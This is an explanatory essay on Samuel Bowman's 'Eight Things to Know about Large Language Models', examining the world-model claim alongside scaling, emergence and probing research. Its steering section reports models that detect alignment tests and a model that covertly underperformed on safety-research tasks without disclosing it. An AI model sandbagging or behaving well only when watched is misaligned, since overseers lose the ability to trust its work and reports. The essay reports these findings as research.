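# Sam Bowman's "Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models" and the dispute over world models

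## What the essay claims and how firmly

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* is a short survey by the computer scientist Samuel Bowman, posted on 2 April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. It summarizes in eight claims what researchers then knew about the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems, called large language models (LLMs), are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how text continues. Their developers usually train them further to follow instructions. The third claim, that LLMs "often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world", is now a standard citation against the view that such models only reproduce statistical patterns in text.

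Bowman was an associate professor at New York University, but according to his homepage he had been on leave since the summer of 2022 and spent most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. He was therefore describing a group he belonged to when he wrote in the introduction that the eight claims reflect views "reasonably widely shared" among the researchers who have been developing LLMs, a group "largely based in private labs". These researchers had seen more of the models than anyone else, and many also had careers that depended on them. The wider field was less sure. In a spring 2022 survey that Bowman cites, 51% of language-technology researchers agreed that some important practical problems would need strong built-in structure designed by experts, such as a universal grammar, which implies a limit to what LLMs alone can do.

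Bowman wrote for scholars, advocates and lawmakers outside the technical community. He thought they should lead in deciding what to do with LLMs, and he wanted to inform them without telling them what to want. He ran no new experiments. All the evidence and most of the arguments come from earlier papers, which he asks readers to consult and cite directly, so anyone who cites the essay for the third claim is relying on the papers listed under it.

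*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists a journal version of the essay, published in 2024 in the second volume of *Critical AI*. The venue suits the essay's purpose, since Duke University Press's page describes the journal as being for scholars across disciplines and interested readers outside the academy. The early reviewers worked from the April 2023 preprint, so the preprint's wording is the one that matters for understanding their responses.

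### How developers make a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's parameters, which are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. A network "represents" something about the world when a pattern in its activations stands for a fact about what the text describes, for example that the key in a story is now in the drawer.

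Most of the cost of an LLM goes into pretraining. The network takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that the word that came next gets a slightly higher probability in similar contexts. Developers repeat this over as many as a trillion words.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The usual formula averages −log *p* over the whole test text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. The loss would be zero if the model always gave that word a probability of one, and about 0.69 (using natural logarithms) if it always gave it a probability of one half.

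A model that has only been pretrained tends to continue an instruction rather than follow it, because it has learned to continue text. One workaround is to write a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "The translation of 'cat' in French is". A more lasting solution is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples or with feedback. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, people judge the model's outputs, and the training strengthens the behavior they prefer.

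### The eight claims

In slightly plainer words than Bowman's, the claims are these:

1. LLMs get more capable in a predictable way as developers spend more on them, even if nobody improves the basic design.
2. Many important skills nevertheless turn up unpredictably, so that a lab training a larger model is, in Bowman's phrase, "buying a mystery box".
3. LLMs often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world.
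4. Nobody has a reliable technique for steering LLMs, that is, for getting them to behave as their developers intend.
5. Experts cannot yet interpret the inner workings of LLMs.
6. Human performance on a task is no upper limit on what an LLM can do at it.
7. An LLM need not express the values of its creators, or the values in the web text that it learned from.
8. Brief interactions with an LLM are often misleading.

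Claim 3, that LLMs contain representations of the world, seems to conflict with claim 5, that experts can't interpret what goes on inside them. Bowman answers that researchers in 2023 had coarse tools for checking whether a model represents a few specific kinds of information, such as colors, but no technique for laying out the knowledge, reasoning or goals behind a given output. He adds that techniques that at first seem to give insight into LLMs often turn out later to be severely misleading. This warning applies to some of the tools on which claim 3 depends.

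### The third claim, read closely

Bowman uses "often" in the heading but is much more cautious in the paragraph under it, writing that LLMs develop internal representations of the world "to some extent" and that current models seem to do this "only weakly and sporadically". "Often" and "sporadically" are hard to reconcile. The most charitable reading is that "often" covers the range of experiments in which researchers found some sign of a representation, while "sporadically" describes how dependably any one model forms and uses them. But a few lines later, after the evidence, Bowman refers to the "often-rich representations of the world" that LLMs develop in training. Readers can therefore quote either a strong or a weak version of the claim from the same page.

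Bowman also expected models' representations of the world to become more robust as systems grew, because the evidence for them was clearest in the largest and most recent models. This forecast is in slight tension with claim 2, that nobody can tell from the trend when a particular skill will arrive. It is still reasonable as a statement about the general direction, because Bowman reports that performance across a broad set of tasks tends to improve with scale, but it can't be used to predict that a given model will represent a given thing.

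"Learn and use" means both that a network forms a pattern that tracks some fact and that this pattern affects its output. The first can be true without the second. To show that the model uses the pattern, a researcher has to change the activations directly and see whether the output changes to match.

The most important word in Bowman's heading is "representations". He makes a fairly modest claim about them, that they let a model reason in a way that does not depend on the exact wording of the text. "World model" usually means more than that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says the term often refers in machine learning to internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world, including causality and intuitive physics. The strong notion at issue in the later dispute is a *coherent* world model, which treats the same situation alike however the system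 got there, tells different situations apart and carries over to new tasks. An LLM could track where the characters in a story are standing without having a coherent world model. Bowman does write of "increasingly accurate and usable internal models of the world", but in a closing discussion of future systems that he marks as more speculative and not necessarily a shared view.

Bowman supports claim 3 with seven pieces of evidence of different kinds. Some concern a model's internal representations of color words, which mirror human color perception, of the places and properties of objects in a story, and of how likely a statement is to be true. Others concern only a model's outputs. Models passed tests of common sense designed to contain no purely textual clues, and they inferred what a document's author knows or believes and continued the document accordingly. This behavior is easier to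 explain if the model represents something about the world, but it doesn't show what the representation is or rule out a shortcut that the test's designers missed.

Bowman sets all this against an intuition he calls common, that an LLM only predicts the next word from statistics and therefore can learn and reason only about text. He mostly disputes the inference rather than the premise. The premise, he writes, is "technically correct in some cases", though it can mislead, and it is literally false of models that also learn from human feedback, images or software tools. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a similar position. It says the description "just autocomplete" is partly true, since base models do train on next-word prediction, but confuses the training objective with the deployed system. Neither point settles what a model has learned internally, because a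 system might predict text with or without representing what the text is about.

Bowman also deliberately sets aside whether LLMs should be described as understanding language, or with words like "know" and "try", and whether they are conscious. He considers these questions largely separate from his eight claims. A critic who accepts every experiment he lists can still deny that LLMs understand anything.

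### What happened to the claim in retelling

The essay spread quickly. Three days after it appeared, Simon Willison (2023) called it "succinct, readable and dense". The Next Platform (2023), a trade publication on high-performance computing, recommended it to nearly everyone, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in a post titled *Eight Things to Know about LLMS*, called it "a good overview". Both reprinted the eight claims as a bare list. Most people probably first saw the claims in that form, since the abstract of *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* also lists them without the qualifier "weakly and sporadically".

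James Grimmelmann warmly recommends the essay to other legal scholars in *Words of Wisdom* (2023), a review for the legal scholarship site Jotwell. He also describes LLMs as "syntactic engines (or stochastic parrots)" and says that all they do is predict the statistical properties of written text. "Stochastic parrot" is the best-known label for the view that Bowman is usually cited against. Grimmelmann seems to see no conflict, and there may be none, because he accepts the premise that Bowman calls technically correct in some cases and, like Bowman, doesn't conclude that the abilities must be trivial. His claim that prediction is all LLMs do is still more categorical than anything in the essay.

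On Bowman's third claim, Grimmelmann writes that LLMs can give instructions for drawing pictures, draw inferences about an author's beliefs and make valid moves in board games, which are tasks "usually thought of as requiring abstract reasoning about a model of the world". Bowman's board-game example concerns models that learned to play from lists of individual moves without ever seeing a full depiction of the board. The experiment behind it used Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on moves from the game Othello, with no English text. Grimmelmann's review attributes its result to LLMs.

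Grimmelmann's account also changes the finding. The researchers were trying to explain how Othello-GPT made legal moves, and they discovered that its activations contained a representation of the state of the board. That discovery is what bears on Bowman's claim. Without it, the legal moves show only a skill that a network might have acquired in any number of ways. The account also replaces "representations" with "a model of the world", although Grimmelmann is careful to present this as what people usually suppose about such tasks.

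Others were less careful than Bowman. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes a 2023 statement by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who wasn't discussing Bowman's paper but drew on the same experiment: "the work on Othello-GPT is a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models". Ng admits that there is no agreed scientific test for understanding, then concludes that LLMs understand the world to some extent. He generalizes from a board-game network to language models, and from a represented board to a model of the world, and then draws a conclusion about understanding, a question Bowman had left out. Each of these steps might be right, but each needs its own evidence, which the Othello result alone doesn't supply.

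### Two rules for reading the evidence

Bowman offers two rules for judging what an LLM can do under his eighth claim. The first is that failing at a task does not show that a model lacks the skill. A model will often fail and then succeed when someone rewords the request. Adding the instruction to "think step by step" let models solve whole categories of math and reasoning problems that they otherwise failed. Even when one LLM fails consistently, another may succeed.

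The second rule is that a single success does not show a general skill, because a model may have memorized the example or a narrow strategy for it. Grimmelmann notes that GPT-4 could solve coding-competition questions posted online before its training data cutoff, but not questions posted even a week after. Bowman applies the rule to his own evidence. One of the seven items under claim 3 is a well-known demonstration in which a version of GPT-4, trained without any visual information, wrote code that drew a recognizable unicorn. He labels it "potentially cherry-picked" there and cites it again under claim 8 as the sort of success that proves little.

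Bowman writes that positive results on well-designed measures are "much more reliable than negative results", although he grants that some failures, as with negation, look systematic. This is sensible advice about skills, which a model can have and fail to show. It protects the weak version of claim 3 much better than the strong one. A model that fails whenever someone rephrases a problem may still represent some of the relevant facts. But a coherent world model is supposed to give the same answer about the same situation however the system arrived at that situation, so a pattern of such failures is evidence against the strong version.

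## Scaling, unpredictable skills and steering since 2023

Bowman's forecast that larger models would represent the world more robustly relies on his first two claims, which concern what developers can and can't expect when they pay for a larger model.

### What more computing power buys

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's pretraining loss before anyone trains the model. For training compute, the usual form is

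*L*(*C*) = *c* + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

Here *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and researchers find *a*, *b* and *c* by fitting the curve to small models. The constant *c* is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The rest of the loss shrinks as a power of compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put the exponent *b* at about 0.05. At that value, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining removable loss.

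Bowman's best example is GPT-4. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* recounts that OpenAI accurately predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance by extrapolating a trend from small models that together took about 0.1% of the resources GPT-4 needed. Few software projects allow such a forecast, and this predictability helps explain why investors were willing to pay for the next model.

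Bowman adds that this works "even without targeted innovation". He notes that the designs of OpenAI's first three GPT models hardly differ, though GPT-3 took roughly 20,000 times as much computation to train as the original. The phrase means that spending more is enough to get a better model, not that new ideas contribute nothing. Evidence that new ideas helped therefore can't refute it, but can show that it is a poor guide to how models have improved since.

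The best public data on pretraining loss come from OpenAI. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods merely harness what comes out of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to share their pretraining losses, and published OpenAI's own. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. This means that the models typically gave the correct next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

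In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, if compute grows by the same factor every year, the loss should instead fall a little more slowly each year. At an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 by compute alone would take at least 37 times GPT-4's compute, although the exponent varies with the kind of data.

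Cotra, Denain and Cunningham discuss several hypotheses for the speed-up and what further data would help to decide between them. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum reply to METR, gw proposes the mundane explanation that OpenAI, having failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had accumulated and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that came out around the time of the speed-up as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw offers this explanation as the default hypothesis, not as established fact. It is consistent with a disclosure from Anthropic. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations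 to train. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a fifth of that figure, so a frontier model in 2026 didn't need vastly more compute than GPT-4.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) relays the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement, and notes that OpenAI admits the test sample is small. The post doubts that this explains the break. The most important limitation for Bowman's claim is that OpenAI plotted loss against dates rather than training compute. Raschka (2026) touches on this in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wishing for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without the compute figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better methods.

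Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two kinds of invention at small scale. They took a representative model design and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Bowman's phrase leaves out a lot of this progress, though little of it came from redesigning the network, the kind of innovation he mostly had in mind. Patel and Han warn that their results may not carry over to large models, where the main value of a new design is often that it makes a bigger training run possible. Similarly, Davidson (2026) writes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations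 help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. The effects of spending and innovation then multiply, so the credit can't be cleanly divided between them.

Loss also doesn't measure the effects of anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability.

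The research organization Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this index, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. GPT-4.5, a larger model without reasoning training, is about the closest thing to a test of scale alone. It scored 137.6, clearly above GPT-4o's 129, as Bowman would have predicted. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had reached 142.7 two months earlier.

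Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, looked for the same effect in 19 reasoning models with public parameters. At equal pretraining loss, scores still rose by 6.9 index points a year with newer models, about half the rate at which the best public models were improving. So spending more on pretraining does make models better, as Bowman said, but it accounts for only part of their improvement since GPT-4.

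### Sudden skills and sudden scores

Bowman's second claim is that developers can't use the same trends to predict which skills a new model will have. His main evidence came from Jason Wei and colleagues, who showed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that on some tasks models score close to random guessing as they grow, then improve sharply. Across the 202 tasks in the benchmark BIG-Bench, performance improved gradually on some and abruptly on some, and stayed level, got worse or fluctuated on others.

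Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Most of the tasks with abrupt gains used all-or-nothing measures, which score an answer with one wrong digit the same as a completely wrong one. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump became a steady improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh measure.

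The objection rests on simple arithmetic. If an answer takes ten steps, each step is right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, then the whole answer is right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Ten-step answer fully right | Hundred-step answer fully right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 80% | 11% | practically never |
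| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |

The model's accuracy per step improves more between the first two rows than between the next two, but its score on whole answers rises by 11 points first and then by 49. On a test of 100 questions, the model with 50% accuracy per step would probably get none right, so the test would not show its progress up to that point.

The obvious reply is that people need whole answers. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and a user who can finally rely on a model to finish a task has gained something new, even if accuracy per step rose smoothly. Willison (2026) wrote in January that models released two months earlier had got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", which opened up many harder coding problems. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois, who works on later-stage training at OpenAI, likewise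 attributes the feeling of sudden progress to falling error rates per step and a threshold of reliability.

Schaeffer and colleagues disputed that skills appear suddenly, while Bowman claims that they appear unpredictably, so both can be right. If accuracy per step rises smoothly, a developer could in principle forecast it and calculate the score for whole answers. In practice, the score for a ten-step answer depends on the tenth power of per-step accuracy, which magnifies small errors in the forecast. If a forecast of 95% per step is off by two percentage points either way, the score for whole answers could be anywhere between 48% and 74%, and the range is wider for longer tasks.

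Someone also has to think of testing for the skill. People seem to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn a new task from a handful of examples only after OpenAI had trained it. They discovered that it did better on hard problems when it wrote out its reasoning months after the public had started using it. No scoring rule would have helped predict a skill that nobody was testing for, and this seems to be the best surviving argument for Bowman's claim.

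Forecasts of LLM performance on single tasks have been poor, and some have been too low. Bowman describes a 2021 competition in which professional forecasters, with access to experts and money at stake, predicted the best LLM performance on two tasks for each of the next four years. A year later, the results were already well above the consensus forecast for 2024. More recently, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho pooled existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on a task followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

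Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss wouldn't be enough to predict its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss is not always the more accurate one. For example, one model might answer eight of ten yes-or-no questions correctly with 60% confidence, but be 99% sure of its two wrong answers. Another might get only six right but be 60% sure of every answer. The first model would have an average loss of 1.33 and the second 0.67, because confident mistakes increase the loss so much.

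Pachocki predicts further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but his post, too, gives no way to tell from the loss what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, commented on the graph that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear where on it, as quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase.

Averages over many tasks are more predictable than individual skills. METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. Epoch's index rose in a nearly straight line for two years.

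These trends are steady only between breaks, though. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's original estimate as a doubling every seven months, or a factor of about 3.3 a year instead of 10. In November 2026, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above the index's earlier trend.

The accelerations also vary in timing between developers and do not show up on every measure. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the rate of improvement roughly doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 but for Anthropic's only in late 2025, and suggests that both changes may reflect the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a set of unusual coding problems on which models get five attempts and no outside tools.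 A developer can therefore be fairly confident of general improvement, but the details are still hard to predict, as Bowman's term "mystery box" implies.

### Steering

Bowman states his fourth claim, on steering, more exactly in the text than in the heading. He writes that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning "produce useful systems", but can't guarantee that a model will behave appropriately in every plausible situation it meets after release. They also can't make it try to behave as well as its skills and knowledge allow. A single bad failure is enough to show that a technique doesn't meet this demanding standard.

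Bowman also grants that steering gets easier in one respect as models grow. Larger models grasp human concepts better, so they are better at learning the rule a developer has in mind, and many methods work better on them, at least for simple tasks. But he expected another problem to get worse, because a more capable model can better recognize the circumstances in which it is trained and may learn to behave well only in those. Recent models have become better at distinguishing tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because something about the setting looks fake.

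Anthropic has since published evidence on both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehavior to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the temptation oneself. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, the failure Bowman had warned about.

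The experiment suggests that teaching a model the reasons for good behavior can carry over to more situations than training it on examples, though it doesn't show that developers can now rely on this. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The statement deserves some weight because a company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness in its own product.

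OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% in matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The model's output did not disclose that its work was worse. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, one of the main tools for steering models, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

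Steering methods have improved since 2023, and the products are far more useful, but Bowman's claim that no method comes with a guarantee still holds.

### The remaining claims

Claim 5, that experts can't interpret the inner workings of LLMs, is still broadly true. Pachocki calls the training process behind modern AI "less interpretable" than software that people design for a purpose. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal that labs stop at agreed limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior reaches set milestones. The proposal would make little sense if labs already had that ability.

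In his sixth claim, Bowman wrote only that LLMs could "at least potentially" outperform people on many tasks, a caution that now looks dated. In November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers it is named after, reported that month in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a proof-checking program had certified the proof and that human experts had understood it.

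Bowman's seventh claim is that a model need not express the values of its creators or of the web. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that sets out how the model should act and why, which shows that a developer can at least aim for values other than the average of the model's training text. Bowman hoped that outside bodies might help write such documents, but Anthropic wrote this one, so the part of the claim about creators is still more a possibility than a description of current practice.

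*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, provides a good recent measurement for claim 8, that brief interactions mislead. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Someone who asked each question once would have seen only the higher scores.

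## The evidence that models represent the world

Better scores and lower loss don't show how a model arrives at its answers, so the case for Bowman's third claim depends mostly on experiments that look inside the network. The claim combines three premises:

- A researcher can read a fact about the world off the model's activations.
- The model uses that fact to produce its output.
- The representation doesn't depend on the exact wording of the text, so "the key is in the drawer" and "the drawer holds the key" have the same effect.

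### Probes and interventions

To find out whether a fact is readable, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. They might run the network on thousands of stories, label each story according to whether the door in it is locked, train the probe on most of the stories and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h*)

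Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of learned weights, and σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activations lie along that direction.

A probe can succeed by picking up an accidental correlation, and a powerful probe may work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. Researchers therefore train the same probe on an untrained network, or on shuffled labels, and check that it does much worse. Even then, a successful probe supports only the premise that the fact is readable. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the analogy of block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't represent it.

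To show that a model uses the information it represents, a researcher has to change the model's activations and see how its output changes. One method is to run the model on "The capital of France is", save its activations, and then run it on "The capital of Germany is" with some of the saved activations swapped in. If the model now answers "Paris", the swapped activations carry information that affects the answer.

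Bowman's list mixes these kinds of evidence:

| Item in Bowman's list | Kind of evidence | Premises it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Color words | Readout from activations | Readable |
| Objects in stories | Probe and intervention | Readable, used and, in part, independent of wording |
| Real-world geography | Probe | Readable |
| State of a game board | Probe and intervention | Readable and used |
| Whether a statement is true | Probe, and outputs | Readable |
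| Author's beliefs, drawings, common-sense tests | Outputs only | None directly |

The items in the last row are the easiest to overrate. The common-sense tests include Winograd schemas, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". Replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to, and a reader can't tell this from the grammar. As with GPT-4's unicorn, success doesn't rule out a shortcut. Millière and Buckner describe a similar reason for caution about inferred beliefs. GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about a character with a false belief, but its performance dropped significantly when another researcher made small changes to the stories that left the required inference the same.

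### Colors and places

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared language models' representations of 18 common English color words with a map of human color perception, on which the distance between two colors corresponds to how different they look. They placed each word on the map using the names that 51 people had given to 330 color samples. The models were BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learn by filling in missing words or spotting substituted ones rather than by continuing a text.

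Abdou and colleagues first tested whether words with similar activations name similar-looking colors. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking, BERT's best layer scored 0.24 when all the words appeared in the same set of sentences. The relation disappeared when they shuffled the colors, so it is probably real. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23, and simple counts of which words occur near each other scored up to 0.17. When they trained linear probes to predict the colors, BERT and ELECTRA scored at most 0.76 and 0.78, compared with 0.70 to 0.72 for the simpler methods.

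Bowman's statement that models' representations of color words "closely mirror" human color perception is therefore generous. Larger versions of BERT matched human perception better than smaller ones, which fits his forecast about scale, but the study didn't test whether the models use this color information. Bowman also cites work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick as support for internal representations of color and space. According to *Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), that work relied on prompting, which makes it evidence about the models' outputs rather than their internal representations.

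The geography result is weaker still. Bowman cites *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) for his claim that models "use similar representations for facts about real-world geography". The researchers trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories from a model's activations for their names. The average error was between 2,500 kilometers, about the distance from Paris to Moscow, and 5,000 kilometers. The probes could usually find the right continent. In a separate test, they were more than 80% accurate at telling whether two countries share a border, compared with 50% for guessing.

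Liétard and colleagues conclude that the models encode "limited geographic information", and not significantly more than Word2Vec, another older method that assigns each word fixed numbers. GPT-2, the only model they tested that predicts the next word, did worst on almost every task. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than the smaller versions, again in line with Bowman's forecast. But the study does not show that a model *uses* a map, so the source Bowman cites does not support the verb in his sentence.

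### Objects in stories

The best evidence on Bowman's list from models trained on ordinary text is in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas (2021). They studied two pretrained models, BART and T5, in two small worlds. One consists of beakers of colored liquid and instructions to pour, drain or mix the liquids. The other is a text adventure game with rooms, doors and containers. After fine-tuning the models on each world, they trained linear probes to read off the current situation.

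For T5, the probe got everything right about an individual beaker 75.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed since the start of the story. The probe recovered the contents of *all* the beakers in only 14.3% of cases, though the assumption of no change never did. In the adventure game, the probe recovered the whole situation 53.8% of the time, compared with about 10% under that assumption and 11% for a network with random parameters. Pretraining contributed more to these results than fine-tuning did, so the models seem to have learned much of the relevant skill from general text.

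The intervention used two stories that opened with the same description of the beakers. One story ended with someone draining the first beaker, and the other with someone draining the second. Belinda Li and colleagues took the activations from the first story and replaced those for the description of the second beaker with the ones from the second story. No actual text had produced this combination, which should represent both beakers as empty. T5 then wrote a next instruction that made sense with both beakers empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered stories. BART did so 57.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%.

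This supports the claim that the models use their representations, as well as the claim that probes can read them. It also gives some support to the claim that the representations don't depend on wording, because the probes recovered consequences that the text didn't state. For example, "You close the chest" implies that the chest is not open, and only about half of the actions in the adventure game shared any words with the facts that the probe had to recover. But the models' representations were often incomplete, even though a human reader would find these worlds very easy. This is close to what Bowman meant by "weakly and sporadically". The experiment also leaves open whether the models' mistakes come from mistakes in what they represent.

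### Truth

Bowman also writes that models often have well-calibrated internal representations of how likely a claim is to be true. One of his sources is *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), in which Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find such a representation without telling the probe which answers are right. Their method turns each question into two texts, one answered "Yes" and the other "No". It then trains a probe to give the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true that minimize

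[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The left-hand term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as they should. The right-hand term penalizes a probe that assigns a probability of 50% to everything.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that these conditions don't single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe could give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 to every question with that property and the reverse to every other question. Both terms would then be zero, so the method would not favor a probe that tracks truth over one that tracks letter counts.

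They also showed that the problem arises in practice. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews, the method's accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance (50%). In many runs, the probe had learned to detect the added word perfectly. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character named Alice, the probe learned to detect her opinion. The activations still contained information about the reviews, though less prominently. So Farquhar and colleagues refuted a method for finding what a model represents as true, but didn't show that models lack such representations.

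Probes trained on labeled statements avoid this problem but have others. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that one such probe failed on negated versions of its training statements (recounted in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). A probe for truth should classify "Paris is not in France" as false if it classifies "Paris is in France" as true.

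Poulis and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models, and report in most detail on one with 32 layers. From layer 4 of that model, a probe trained on simple statements about cities was almost perfect on other statements of that kind, but in layers 4 to 10 it systematically classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true. By the middle layers, it was accurate on both kinds. An experimenter who looked only at an early layer would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent truth, because the model only computes it in later layers.

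The same study found that these probes are reliable mainly for recalled facts and become less reliable when the model has to count or do several steps of arithmetic. Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the directions the probes found. According to Poulis and colleagues, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had already found that truth probes carry over well to simple logical variants of a statement but less well to harder question sets. As of 2026, there is good evidence that models contain readable information about the truth of simple factual statements, but not that they have one general representation of truth.

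### Othello-GPT

The experiment that did most to popularize the world-model claim avoided these complications by using the game Othello, a world that researchers can specify completely. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. One move can therefore change the color of several discs far from the new one.

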